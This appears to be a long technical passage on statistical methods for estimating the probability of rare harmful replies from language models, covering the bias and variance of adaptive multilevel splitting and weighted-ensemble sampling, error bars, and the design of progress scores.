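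Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) show in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that the estimate stays unbiased under almost any random rule for the number of copies, as long as the program divides a walker's weight by its expected number of copies. In the ten-walker example, each copy of a promising walker gets a weight of 0.1/2.5, or 0.04.

### Levels chosen from the walkers themselves

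Many splitting methods set their levels during the run, using the same walkers to choose a level and to estimate how many pass it. A population that happens to score unusually high could therefore distort both the level and the estimate.

An idealised algorithm shows that this need not cause a bias. It starts with N complete replies and removes the one with the lowest progress score. In its place it puts a fresh reply, drawn at random from all the replies scoring above the removed one, in the proportions in which the original model would write them. It repeats this until the lowest remaining walker has reached the target. Each removal multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so after J removals

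estimate = (1 − 1/N)ᴶ.

Replacing each score with a measure of its rarity, t, makes the average of this estimate easier to find. The rarity t is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a fresh reply beats the score. A score that half of all replies beat has t = 0.69. The target has t = −ln p, which is 13.8 if p is one in a million.

The chance that a fresh reply lies beyond any given t is e⁻ᵗ, so its position follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. This distribution is memoryless, so if a reply is known to lie beyond some point, its remaining distance from that point is also exponential with mean 1. After each removal, all N walkers therefore lie at independent exponential distances beyond the walker just removed, and the distance to the nearest is exponential with mean 1/N. The level rises by this distance at each step, independently of earlier steps, so the number of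 steps that fit into a distance of −ln p follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = −N ln p.

For any number r, the average of rᴶ under a Poisson distribution with mean m is

sum over j of rʲ × e⁻ᵐ mʲ/j! = e⁻ᵐ × eʳᵐ = e^(−m(1 − r)).

Here r is 1 − 1/N, so 1 − r is 1/N and m(1 − r) is −ln p. The average estimate is therefore e^(ln p), which is p.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, proved that the estimate is also unbiased when the algorithm removes the k lowest-scoring walkers at once, for any k. Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − k/N, with a correction in the last round for the walkers that have already reached the target. Their proof assumes that scores vary continuously, so no two walkers tie.

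### A version that works with real replies

A program cannot directly draw a random reply from all those that score above a level, but it can copy the start of one it already has. In the algorithm that Bréhier and colleagues analyse, the program runs every walker to the end and records the highest score each one reached. It then removes the walkers with the lowest maximum scores. To replace each one, it picks a survivor at random, copies that survivor up to the first step where its score rose above the level, and generates a new ending under the original rules.

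The estimate is provably unbiased for any progress score, any number of walkers and any minimum number of removals per round. The proof covers Markov chains that move in separate steps, where the next state depends only on the present one. A language model's reply fits this description if the state is the whole text so far.

The theorem does require every hit to score above the final level, which an evaluator can ensure by giving hits the top score. The program then won't remove a reply that refuses and then supplies the instructions, even if its score was low until the last sentence, because it ranks complete runs. Splitting with fixed levels could remove such a reply.

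Choosing the level from the population does not bias the estimate here, because whether a survivor has passed the level depends only on its text up to the token that crosses it. The text after that token does not affect the decision, so it is still an ordinary sample from the original model. The argument about S then works as before, with level crossings in place of checkpoints.

### Tied scores

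Ties arise easily when a process moves in steps. If a copied prefix ends at the highest score its parent ever reached, and the new ending never beats it, parent and copy have the same highest score. Bréhier and colleagues found such ties in practice, even in physical simulations with continuous scores. They would be far more common with language models, since a judge such as StrongREJECT's has only five possible scores.

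To keep the estimate unbiased, the program has to remove every walker at or below the level, even if that is more than the planned number. It may copy only walkers that got strictly above the level, and the copies must start from the first point strictly above it. The factor for the round is (N − K)/N, where K is the number of walkers actually removed.

Suppose four walkers out of ten share the lowest score. A correct program removes all four and multiplies the estimate by 0.6. A program that removes them one at a time, multiplying by 0.9 each time, gets 0.9⁴, or 0.656. If this happened at four levels in a row, the final estimate would be 43% too high. Ties cause the opposite error in subset simulation. If 15% of the walkers meet a new level, the method's fixed factor of 0.1 is a third too low.

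When all the walkers tie, none is above the level, so there is nothing to copy. If the target is higher, the run ends with an estimate of zero. The proof that the estimate is unbiased relies on an average that includes these zeros, so an evaluator who discards such runs as failures will overestimate p.

Bréhier and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids ties. The copy starts one step before the crossing, and the program redraws the next step until the copy crosses the level. But this works only if two separate draws almost never get the same score, so it would not help with a judge that scores on a five-point scale.

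### What does introduce a bias

When walkers are complete prompts or lists of activations, the program can't generate a new ending and has to separate the copies by a random walk. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset point out that this adds bias relative to the idealised algorithm, and that the bias disappears only as the number of steps goes to infinity. The adaptive levels are part of the cause, because the walkers that set the level are also the starting points of the chains, and a chain that has barely moved still depends on how the level was set. If the levels were fixed beforehand, even a short walk would leave the mean correct, because every Metropolis–Hastings step preserves the right proportions on average.

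Subset simulation would have a small bias even with perfect chains. With 1,000 walkers, it puts the level at the score of the hundredth best and assumes that a tenth of all replies lie beyond it. The true share, q, varies from run to run. If the level is the score of the m-th best of n independent walkers, the average of 1/q is n/(m − 1). The estimate uses 0.1 where it should use q, so each level multiplies the average estimate by

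0.1 × 1,000/99 = 1.0101.

That makes it about 1% too high per level, or 5% after five levels. The idealised algorithm has no bias because it places the level at the score of the 101st walker, the best of those dropped, which makes the factor exactly 1. In practice the chains aren't perfect, and Wang and colleagues note that the bias of subset simulation shrinks in proportion to 1/N but can go in either direction.

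Adding walkers doesn't correct an error in the starting distribution. For GA-AMLS, splitting can at most guarantee an unbiased estimate for the fitted curve. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* attributes the method's worst underestimates to that fit rather than to chains that were too short.

Calibration factors, such as Wang and colleagues' precision divided by recall, have a similar problem. If the new replies differ from the labelled ones, the factor may be wrong for them, and any error in it carries over in full to the estimate, however well the splitting worked.

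Ratios are biased even when the numerator and denominator are both unbiased. Suppose an evaluator wants the share of harmful replies that open with a refusal. Half of the runs find harmful replies with a total weight of 0.0002, of which 0.0001 belongs to replies that open with a refusal. The other half find 0.0010, of which 0.0009 does. The shares are 50% and 90%, which average 70%. But the average weights are 0.0005 out of 0.0006, so the true share is 83%. The evaluator should add up the weights from all the runs before dividing, so that the bias shrinks as runs accumulate. The same problem affects any average over hits, such as their mean severity, and any estimate of how many times riskier one model is than another.

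Choosing among results after seeing them also introduces a bias. Suppose two progress scores give independent, unbiased estimates, each equally likely to be half the true probability or one and a half times it. An evaluator who runs both and reports the higher, to be cautious, will report 1.25 times the true probability on average. Repeating a run until it gives a nonzero estimate also biases the result upwards. If the estimate is unbiased over all runs and 60% of them return zero, the other 40% must average 2.5 times the true probability. The evaluator can use trial runs to choose the settings, but should then base the estimate on fresh runs and keep all of them.

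Giving more weight to runs or settings that appear more precise favours estimates that are too low. With splitting, a low estimate often comes with a low measured spread, because the run missed the few heavy walkers that would have raised both.

### A limit on overestimation

Wang and colleagues don't claim that their method, SCARCE, is unbiased. To prove their 20-fold limit on overestimation, they use a relative of the martingale. After each level, divide the estimate so far by the true probability of getting that far:

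M = estimated probability of reaching the level / true probability of reaching it.

M starts at 1. If the pass rate used at each level is on average no higher than the true one, M never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. M then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality.

The reason is easiest to see with a gambler who starts with one pound, can't go into debt and plays only games that are fair or worse. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. If the chance were higher, stopping there would leave the gambler with more than one pound on average, which is impossible in such games.

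The weak point is SCARCE's assumption that the true pass rate is at least 0.1 at every level before the last, where it uses a fixed rate of 0.1. Each level is set from a random sample, so even with independent walkers the true rate would fall below 0.1 about half the time, and it would rarely stay above 0.1 through five levels. Wang and colleagues say that the assumption held in their experiments, and cite how close the final estimates came to the reference values. But each final estimate is a product of the rates at all levels, so its closeness doesn't show that the assumption held at each one.

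The effect on the limit is probably small. In the calculation for 1,000 independent walkers, 0.1 divided by the true rate averaged 1.01, so allowing for this would raise the limit from 20 to about 21 over five levels. The effect could be larger for chains that mix poorly, which the calculation doesn't cover. The limit also doesn't account for errors in the calibration factor, which the proof treats as exact.

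Any unbiased estimate that can't be negative has the same limit at the end of a run. If it had more than a 5% chance of being at least 20 times p, its average would exceed p. The weighted ensemble therefore has this limit without an extra assumption. In both cases, the limit gives a lower bound on p but no upper bound, so it helps an evaluator show that a risk is real but not that it is small. For example, an estimate of 0.0001 implies, with 95% confidence, that p is above 0.000005.

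### Unbiased but usually too low

An unbiased method can give estimates below the true value in most runs if a few very high estimates offset them. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.001. Half of that probability comes from direct answers, which the weighted ensemble measures well. The other half comes from replies in which the model refuses and then answers. These replies belong to the unpromising group, which has few walkers, each with a large weight. Only one run in ten therefore contains such a reply, and that reply adds 0.005 to the estimate.

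Nine runs in ten then return 0.0005, and the tenth returns 0.0055. The average is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 = 0.001, as the proof requires. But an evaluator who does five runs has a 59% chance of seeing 0.0005 every time. In that case, the estimate is half the true value, and a confidence interval based on the spread of the results has zero width.

Specialists call this "apparent bias". Bréhier and colleagues saw it when they estimated the same probability with different progress scores. With too few runs, the confidence intervals for different scores didn't overlap, although each estimate was unbiased. Any progress score gives the right mean, so an evaluator can check an estimate by repeating it with a very different score. If the two results clearly disagree, at least one set of runs is too small. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both scores may lead the runs to miss the same kind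 of reply.

The idealised algorithm that removes the lowest walker shows a milder version of the same effect. If p is one in a million, the Poisson distribution gives these results:

| Walkers | Average estimate (millionths) | Runs with an estimate below p | Estimate from the average logarithm (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 71% | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 57% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 52% | 0.99 |

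The last column shows the probability an evaluator gets by averaging the logarithms of the estimates and converting the result back. People often work with logarithms when probabilities span many orders of magnitude, but the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased downwards, because it falls more when the estimate is too low than it rises when the estimate is too high by the same amount. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5p or 1.5p, so that its average is p. The natural logarithms are 0.69 below ln p and 0.41 above it, so their average is 0.14 below ln p, which corresponds to 0.87p.

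When the relative error is small, the average logarithm is too low by about half the square of that error. A relative error of 20% lowers it by about 0.02, which hardly matters, but the bias grows quickly as the estimates become noisier. A single estimate of zero makes the average minus infinity, and leaving out the zeros pushes the result upwards instead. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by averaging the estimates before taking the logarithm. They can't do this when each prompt gets a single noisy estimate and the forecast fits a line to the logarithms, as in the extrapolation over prompts that Jones and colleagues propose. In that case, the forecast can be biased even if the estimates are unbiased.

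## How copies with shared ancestors affect the variance

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use, and copying adds noise. All copies of a prefix share whatever it has already determined about the outcome. If a partial reply is bound to end in a refusal, all ten copies of it will too. Ten prefixes that the model wrote independently would differ in how likely they are to lead to the behaviour, so an evaluator learns more from them about how often it occurs.

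### What a copy is worth

The law of total variance separates the two sources of noise. Suppose an evaluator takes k independent prefixes, continues each one m times, and counts the share of continuations that end in the behaviour. If v is the prefix value,

variance of the share = Var(v)/k + [average of v(1 − v)]/(km).

The first part of the variance comes from differences between prefixes, and the second from differences between continuations of the same prefix. Making more copies of each prefix (raising m) shrinks only the second part, while starting from more prefixes (raising k) shrinks both.

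Suppose one walker in ten passes a checkpoint, and one in a hundred of those is live, with a prefix value of 0.5. All other walkers, whether they passed or failed, have a prefix value of 0. The true probability is p = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The progress score does not distinguish live prefixes from dead ones that also passed.

Among the prefixes that pass, Var(v) and the average of v(1 − v) are both about 0.0025. Continuing ten independent prefixes once each gives a share with a variance of about 0.0005. Continuing one prefix ten times gives a variance of about 0.0027, more than five times as much. Ten copies of one prefix therefore estimate the share about as precisely as 1.8 independent prefixes, and even a million copies would be only about as precise as two.

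In a run of the whole procedure with 1,000 walkers, about 100 pass, and on average one of them is live. The program drops the 900 that failed and makes ten copies of each survivor, each with a weight of about 0.0001. In 37% of runs there is exactly one live prefix, which leads to about five hits and an estimate near the correct value of 0.0005. Another 37% contain no live prefix and return zero. The other 26% contain two or more and mostly return too high an estimate.

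The relative variance, which is the square of the relative error, is about 1.1. Random variation in the number of live prefixes contributes 1.0, and random variation among their copies contributes 0.1. If the checkpoint is halfway through the reply, the procedure generates as much text as 1,000 full replies. Plain sampling with 1,000 replies has a relative variance of 2.0. Splitting therefore reduces the relative error only modestly, from 141% to 105%.

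Making more copies can't fix this. With 100 copies of each survivor instead of ten, the second contribution drops from 0.1 to 0.01, but the first stays at 1.0, and 37% of runs still return zero. The extra copies also use computation that could have gone into new walkers. In the table, the total amount of text generated is fixed at 1,000 full replies.

| Copies of each survivor | Walkers at the start | Relative variance | Runs with no live prefix |
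|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,818 | 1.1 | 16% |
| 3 | 1,538 | 0.87 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 37% |
| 30 | 500 | 2.1 | 61% |
| 100 | 182 | 5.6 | 83% |

In the first row, the program makes no copies. It stops the walkers that fail and uses the saved computation to start new ones, which works as well as making ten copies. Three copies are slightly better, thirty are no better than plain sampling, and a hundred are much worse. Glasserman and colleagues' rule is to make 1/(pass rate) copies of each survivor, which would be ten here. This suits survivors with equal chances of success. When survivors selected by the score still have very different chances, the best number is smaller.

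### The best and worst cases

Sharing an ancestor does no harm when every walker at a level has the same prefix value, because a copy is then as good as a new prefix. The idealised algorithm from the last section, which replaces the lowest walker with a fresh independent reply, therefore gives a target for real methods. Bréhier and colleagues, who analysed that algorithm, give its exact relative variance when it replaces one walker at a time:

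relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1, which is close to (−ln p)/N.

For p = 0.000001 and N = 1,000, −ln p is 13.8, so the relative variance is about 0.014 and the relative error about 12%. A run draws N(1 − ln p) replies on average, which is about 14,800 here. Plain sampling with 14,800 replies would have a relative error of more than 800%.

Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018) proved in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that when N is large, the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution whose variance doesn't depend on how many walkers are replaced in each round. An evaluator can therefore put a 95% margin of 1.96 × √((−ln p)/N) around the estimate, which is 23% either side in this example. They caution that they don't know how quickly the distribution becomes normal as N grows, and that the speed may depend on p.

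Real splitting has to copy prefixes, and the theory for it came later. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, studied the version that removes the lowest-scoring walker and regrows it from a copy of another. For large N they found

N × relative variance = −ln p + (2/p²) × ∫ V(q) q dq, from q = p to q = 1.

Here q is the probability of reaching a level, and V(q) is the variance of the prefix values among walkers that have just reached it. The first term is the same as in the ideal case. The integral is the variance added by shared ancestors, and it grows with differences in prefix value that aren't reflected in the score. If the score ranks prefixes exactly by their true value, V(q) is zero at every level, and real copying does as well as drawing fresh replies.

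In the worst case, each level contains both walkers whose text so far makes the behaviour certain and walkers whose text rules it out, and the score doesn't distinguish them. Cérou and colleagues show that the variance can then approach, but not exceed, twice that of plain sampling with N runs. The algorithm also makes about N × (−ln p) replacements. At p = 0.000001, that means nearly 15 times as many replies as plain sampling with N runs, although most of the replacements are only partly new. If each replacement counts as a full reply, the variance could be up to 30 times that of plain sampling with the same number of replies.

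Cérou and colleagues point out that importance sampling does not guarantee a finite variance. But their own theorem covers only processes and scores that change continuously, whereas text grows in jumps and a judge may have only five possible scores. For language models, the formula is therefore a useful guide to what drives the variance, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

### Where the weighted ensemble's noise comes from

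Liu and colleagues derived a corresponding formula for the weighted ensemble in October 2026. For large N, the variance of the estimate is about σ²/N, where

σ² = sum over checkpoints and groups of (π²/α) × U + sum over checkpoints and groups of (π²/α) × V.

π is the share of ordinary replies that would fall into the group at that checkpoint, and α is the share of the walkers the group receives. U measures how much the prefix value typically changes while the model writes the next stretch of text, and V measures how much prefix values differ within the group. The first sum is the noise from extending walkers, and the second is the noise from redrawing them. Only the first sum includes the start of the reply, which counts as a checkpoint with a single group, because there is nothing to redraw there.

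U is large when the next stretch of text strongly affects the outcome, for example by determining whether the model refuses. V is large when a group mixes live prefixes with dead ones, because the draw may then lose the live ones. The factor π²/α reflects the weight of each walker. When a group has a lot of probability but few walkers, each walker has a large weight, so chance events in that group change the estimate a lot.

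Suppose the walkers in the example above are split into two groups, the tenth that pass the checkpoint and the rest, and each group gets half of the 1,000 places. The table shows how much each step adds to the relative variance, calculated with the formula.

| Step | Plain sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first half | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Redrawing within groups | 0 | 0.2 |
| Writing the second half | 1.0 | 0.2 |
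| Total | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The weighted ensemble cuts the noise of the second half by a factor of five, because the promising group has five times as many walkers as it would under plain sampling. Redrawing the group adds some of that noise back, because the group mixes one live prefix with about 99 dead ones. The method doesn't reduce the noise of the first half, since all the walkers start from the same empty reply and there is no earlier checkpoint. The total is a little worse than the 1.1 for splitting with fixed levels, because half the walkers go to a group that never produces a hit in this example.

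Liu and colleagues' condition for beating plain sampling follows from comparing such totals. One plain run has a variance of p(1 − p), so the weighted ensemble wins if σ² is below p(1 − p), and

plain runs needed / walkers needed = p(1 − p)/σ².

In the example this ratio is about 1.4. It counts only the walkers, so the computation for scoring and grouping them comes on top.

Plain sampling fits the same pattern, with π in place of π²/α and no second sum. For each group, the weighted ensemble therefore multiplies the extension noise by π/α. This factor is below 1 for groups that receive more than their natural share of walkers and above 1 for groups that receive less. Suppose ten groups have equal numbers of walkers, and one unpromising group holds 90% of the probability. Its factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If some harmful replies begin with a refusal and so belong to that group, they produce nine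 times as much extension noise as under plain sampling. This extra noise comes from moving walkers to groups that look more promising, and it can cancel the whole gain.

The formula also implies that the best allocation gives each group walkers in proportion to π × √(U + V), its probability multiplied by the typical size of its chance variation. Equal numbers are a reasonable guess when the evaluator knows neither U nor V, but they waste walkers on groups whose outcome is already certain.

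Improving the score at a single checkpoint would have a limited effect. If the program could recognise live prefixes perfectly at the halfway point, the redrawing noise would vanish, as would almost all the noise from the second half. The total relative variance would still be 1.0, because the live prefixes have to arise by chance in the first half. Recognising promising replies earlier would help much more. Suppose a score can pick out, at an earlier checkpoint, the 3% of walkers that produce all the live prefixes, and these walkers all have equal prospects. If the score can also recognise the live prefixes at the halfway point, and each checkpoint has two groups of equal size, the relative variance falls to about 0.09, which gives a relative error of 30% instead of 118%.

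Two conditions limit how far an evaluator can rely on the formula. First, Liu and colleagues prove it for grouping rules fixed in advance, but the variant they favour forms its early groups by clustering the current walkers' activations, so they treat the formula as an approximation when they use it to compare progress scores. Second, the formula describes the limit of many walkers. In a run with only one live prefix on average, it gives the right variance, but the estimates are far from normally distributed, since more than a third of them are zero.

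Liu and colleagues also give a version that is exact for any number of walkers and any grouping. It replaces π²/α with the squared weights that occur in a run, averaged over all possible runs. It still contains the unknown prefix values, so an evaluator has to estimate those before calculating it from the records of a run.

### How lineages die out

Every redraw loses some prefixes, even if no group is more promising than another. When a program draws 1,000 new walkers at random from 1,000 equally weighted old ones, about 37% of the old ones leave no copies. All the walkers descended from one original walker form a family, and later redraws eliminate more families. The figures below are the expected numbers of surviving families.

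| Redraws | Surviving families out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 632 |
| 5 | 268 |
| 10 | 158 |
| 20 | 88 |
| 50 | 38 |

Selecting promising walkers reduces the number of different openings faster. After 20 checkpoints, a thousand finished replies may have fewer than 88 different openings, and the replies that show the rare behaviour may all share the same one.

Having few surviving families makes the estimate of p worse when the families differ in ways that the groups ignore and the survivors happen to be better or worse than average. If the walkers in each group had identical prefix values, V would be zero in the formula, and losing some of them would not affect the estimate.

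Shared ancestry matters more when the evaluator wants to know something else about the hits, such as their average severity or how many begin with a refusal. Two groups of replies can have the same chance of ending in harm but lead to very different kinds of harm. Cérou and colleagues show that for large N such averages are at best as precise as averages over the same number of independent hits, and they are usually less precise.

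When checkpoints are far apart, the program keeps extending unpromising replies long after it could have redirected the computation. Adding checkpoints reduces this waste, but the program then redraws more often, and each redraw can add noise. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the variance that grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, but it is too loose to show how many to use. For ten stretches of text, five equal groups and 1,000 walkers, it allows a standard deviation of 0.16, which is useless when p is 0.00001.

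The method of drawing is easier to improve. In the ten-walker example, the promising group has two prefixes with values of 0.3 and 0.1, and the program fills five places. Independent draws change the group's contribution to the estimate by about 0.009 either way. Evenly spaced draws give one prefix three copies and the other two, which changes the contribution by only 0.004, so the variance is five times smaller. The difference is even larger for a group that already has the right number of equally weighted walkers, because evenly spaced draws keep every walker, while independent draws lose over a third of them if the group is large. Liu and colleagues' formula assumes independent draws, so it overstates the redrawing noise from evenly spaced draws in both cases.

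A program can also leave such a group alone. Huber and Kim's original rules come close to this, because they split only heavy walkers and merge only light ones. An evaluator who wants frequent checkpoints could therefore check the groups often but redraw only those whose numbers have drifted far from the target.

### Copies that stay alike

Copies of a prefix can take many tokens to diverge. If the most probable token has a probability of 99% at every step, ten copies produce on average fewer than three different texts after 20 tokens and about seven after 100. With checkpoints 20 tokens apart, most copies are therefore still duplicates at the next checkpoint, and making them achieves nothing.

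Lower temperatures make copies much more likely to follow the same path. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each step, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, these become 99.99% and 0.01%. A copy then has a 99% chance of following the most probable path for 100 tokens, compared with 37% at temperature 1. Evaluating a model at the lower temperature therefore requires far more text between checkpoints for copies to diverge.

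Redrawing before the copies have separated can increase the variance. Suppose the program redraws the earlier promising group of five places five times, with independent draws, while the text has barely changed. Each redraw makes it more likely that one of the two original prefixes fills all five places. Five redraws produce 3.4 times the variance of one, and the evaluator learns nothing new between them.

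Copies can also differ in wording but have the same chance of producing the behaviour. Five copies might begin their next sentence in five ways and all go on to refuse. U measures changes in the prefix value, so it doesn't count differences in wording that don't affect the outcome. If the first ten tokens determine whether a model refuses, and the model never reverses a refusal, then every copy made from a refusal at token 100 will also refuse, so the useful checkpoints are within those ten tokens. Later checkpoints are also useful for a failure that can start anywhere in a long reply.

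An evaluator can measure how quickly copies diverge in a trial run that takes little compute. For example, they can take a few prefixes at each planned checkpoint, continue each one several times, and record how soon the copies' progress scores spread out. A checkpoint is too early if copies made at the previous checkpoint still have nearly the same score when they reach it, provided that the score is informative at that stage.

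### Error bars

The simplest error bar for a weighted estimate treats every final walker as an independent draw. With equal weights, this gives a relative error of one divided by the square root of the number of hits. In the example with live and dead prefixes, a run with one live prefix has about five hits, so the formula gives a relative error of 45%, but the true figure is 105%. With 100 copies of each survivor, the same run would have about 50 hits and the formula would give 14%, although the true error would still be about 100%.

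Such intervals exclude the true value far more often than they should. In this example, with ten copies of each survivor, a nominal 95% interval built from the number of hits would contain p in only about half of the runs. Most of the failures are runs that found no live prefix, where both the estimate and the width of the interval are zero.

Assuming independence gives the wrong error even when all survivors have equal prospects. In the three-stage example from the section on copying partial replies, treating the 93 final hits as independent would give an error of about 10%. The true error was 16%, because the pass rates in the first two stages were also uncertain, and the number of final hits doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

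The safest remedy is to repeat the whole procedure from empty replies, with new random numbers each time. The repetitions share no ancestors, so their estimates are independent. The standard deviation of the estimates, divided by the square root of the number of repetitions, is a valid standard error for their average. With few repetitions, the evaluator should also widen the 95% interval by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.26 for ten repetitions or 2.78 for five. These multipliers assume that the estimates are roughly normal.

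Repetition doesn't have to take extra computation, because the evaluator can divide one large population into several small ones. For p = 0.000001, one run of the idealised algorithm with 1,000 walkers has a relative error of 11.8%. The average of ten runs with 100 walkers each has a relative error of 12.2% and needs the same number of replies. Splitting the population therefore loses almost no precision and gives the evaluator an error bar. A weighted ensemble can't be split into too many groups, since dividing 100 walkers into ten groups leaves only ten in each.

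Liu and colleagues ran 40 repetitions for each configuration on one of their story prompts, which makes a proper error bar possible. Their closest result averaged 0.0000125, with a standard deviation of 0.0000207 between runs. The standard error of the average is therefore about 0.0000033, or 26%. The average is only 1.0% from the reference value, but agreement that close is partly luck, because the reference value is itself uncertain by about 28%. (The proportions of zero estimates they report for the weighted ensemble are all multiples of 1/34, so these averages may come from 34 runs, which would raise the 26% to 28%.)

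When an evaluator can afford only one run, its family tree can supply an error bar. Lee and Whiteley (2018) developed this approach in *Variance Estimation in the Particle Filter*, for a family of methods that repeatedly extend and redraw a population. The program labels each walker at the first checkpoint, and every copy inherits the label. At the end, the evaluator adds up the weights of the hits in each family. Apart from a small correction for the number of redraws, the estimated variance is

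F₁² + F₂² + F₃² + …,

where F₁ is the total weight of the hits in the first family, F₂ the total in the second, and so on. The idea is that different families are nearly independent, so each family counts as one observation, however many hits it contains. In the run with one live prefix, all five hits belong to one family, so the estimated standard deviation equals the estimate itself. That is a relative error of 100%, close to the true 105%.

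Du and Guyader later showed in *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* that, under certain conditions, the approach also works when the program tunes its settings from the walkers during the run. Lee and Whiteley's basic formula is for a program that redraws the whole population together, whereas the weighted ensemble draws a set number of walkers from each group. An evaluator using the weighted ensemble should therefore compare the formula's variance estimate with the spread between a few independent runs before relying on it.

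In some cases, no formula can also get a reliable error estimate from the family tree. If only one family survives to the end, the estimated error is 100% regardless of the true error, so the approach needs many more walkers than checkpoints. If a run never finds a live prefix, there are no hits to label, so both the estimate and its error bar are zero. Finding what such a run missed requires more starting walkers or more repetitions.

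### What effective sample size misses

Researchers often report an effective sample size alongside a weighted estimate. It is the effective sample size ratio from Iterative Unalignment, multiplied by the number of samples:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size can stay high even when a proposal model misses a whole class of replies. After copying, it also does not account for shared ancestors, because its formula uses only the weights and not where each walker came from.

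In the ten-walker example, the population after the first checkpoint has five walkers of weight 0.04 and five of weight 0.16, so its effective sample size is 7.4. This figure is the same whether the five promising walkers are copies of two prefixes or, as happens once in 16 runs, of one. The problem is more extreme in splitting with fixed levels. When the program makes ten copies of each of 100 survivors, all 1,000 weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, although there are only 100 different prefixes.

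Calculating the effective sample size from only the hits brings it closer to the quantity of interest, but still treats related hits as independent. Five equally weighted hits from one live prefix have an effective sample size of 5. Applying the same formula to the total weight of each family gives 1, which better reflects how much information the run provides about p.

When Liu and colleagues assigned walkers to groups at random, the reported effective sample size was 4,085, more than five times that of any other configuration in the comparison, but 91.2% of those runs found no hits. They describe the measure as the effective number of rare-event samples. Only 0.1% of the samples in the random configuration were hits, at most about 14 out of a budget of 14,336, so the figure must be for the whole population. Random groups tend to contain similar amounts of probability, which keeps the weights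 nearly equal and the effective sample size high, even though the program does nothing to direct walkers towards the behaviour.

A more informative record would give the number of families among the hits at each checkpoint, meaning the number of different prefixes the hits descend from. Fifty hits that descend from 40 different prefixes at the first checkpoint are strong evidence about p. If they descend from 40 prefixes at the last checkpoint but only two at the first, the run has explored two openings thoroughly, and the estimate depends mostly on how often the model writes those openings.

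## Whether progress can be scored before the behaviour appears

Splitting saves computation only if the program can identify which unfinished replies are more likely to lead to the behaviour. The evaluator can't observe this probability, the prefix value, and has to rely on a progress score, which may be little better than a guess, especially early in a reply.

### The ideal score

The ideal score is the prefix value itself, because redrawing adds no noise when all the members of a group have the same value. Prefix values follow a simple rule:

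value(prefix) = sum over tokens u of P(u | prefix) × value(prefix + u).

A finished reply has a value of 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so in principle a program could work backwards from the finished replies to calculate the value of each partial one. But Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-2 Small chooses from 50,257 tokens at each step, which allows about 10⁴⁷ replies of only ten tokens. Computing the ideal score would also be circular, because the value of the empty reply is p, the probability the evaluator is trying to estimate.

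Estimating prefix values by sampling also requires many samples when the behaviour is rare. Distinguishing a prefix value of 0.0001 from one of 0.00001 takes about 30,000 continuations, which would produce three hits on average in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Doing this for 1,000 walkers at ten checkpoints would take 300 million continuations, whereas plain sampling can measure a probability of 0.00001 to within 10% with ten million.

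Engineers can sometimes derive a good score automatically, because they have a complete description of the system they are simulating. In *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) describe how to do this for equipment whose parts fail and are repaired. The program searches backwards from the failed states to find the smallest number of events that lead from each state to failure. A state's score is the largest such number in the system minus its own number, so it rises as failure gets closer.

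Scoring a run by counting events can miss important differences. In one example from Dengler and colleagues, a system fails only if its backup supply and its mains supply fail in a particular order. Two states with the same parts working can have very different chances of system failure, depending on how soon each part is due to fail. They therefore include the possible times left until each part fails in the score, and stop any run that can no longer reach system failure in the time left.

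This approach doesn't work for language models, even though the evaluator may know every token probability. The backward search would have to cover far too many replies, and the number of steps to failure would barely distinguish one prefix from another. A model gives almost every token some probability, so nearly any prefix is only a sentence away from a harmful statement. Prefixes differ mainly in how probable that sentence is.

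### Harms that are simply present or absent

In classic applications of splitting, the rare event is a high value of something measurable, such as the length of a queue. Yang and colleagues object that many harms from language models have no such scale. Their example is an agent whose combined tool calls delete important data. The judge's verdict is 0 until the data are gone, so it can't show which unfinished runs are closer to deletion.

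An evaluator could train a second model to predict the outcome from a prefix, but Yang and colleagues argue that this is another rare-event problem. The second model needs examples of the behaviour to learn from. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.00001, collecting 1,000 examples would take 100 million runs, ten times as many as plain sampling needs to measure that probability to within 10%.

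The objection is strong if the score has to be accurate, but Liu and colleagues reply that the weighted ensemble needs only a score that separates prefixes with different prospects. It doesn't even need to rank the resulting groups. For example, a program that clusters unfinished replies by similarity may put most refusals in one group and a few odd replies in another, without any information about which group is dangerous. Equal allocation then gives the small group as many walkers as the large one. Some of those walkers will go to unusual but harmless replies, which wastes computation but doesn't bias the estimate.

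This tolerance also makes training examples easier to find. An evaluator could train a score on harmful replies that red-teamers provoked with special prompts, then use it on ordinary prompts, where such replies are rare. The examples would not be representative, but the original model would still write every token and the judge would still decide which replies count as hits. The score would help as long as the provoked replies start out like the spontaneous ones.

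Yang and colleagues' own method also needs a helpful signal, which is its surrogate. When a harm is vaguely defined, both approaches depend on someone finding an early sign of it.

### What a weak score costs

Errors in the score don't bias the estimate, but they can add enough variance to outweigh the whole benefit of splitting. In the last section's example, one prefix in a thousand is live, and the tenth of prefixes that the score marks as promising get half of the 1,000 walkers. In that example, the promising group contained every live prefix. The table shows what happens when the score misses some of them.

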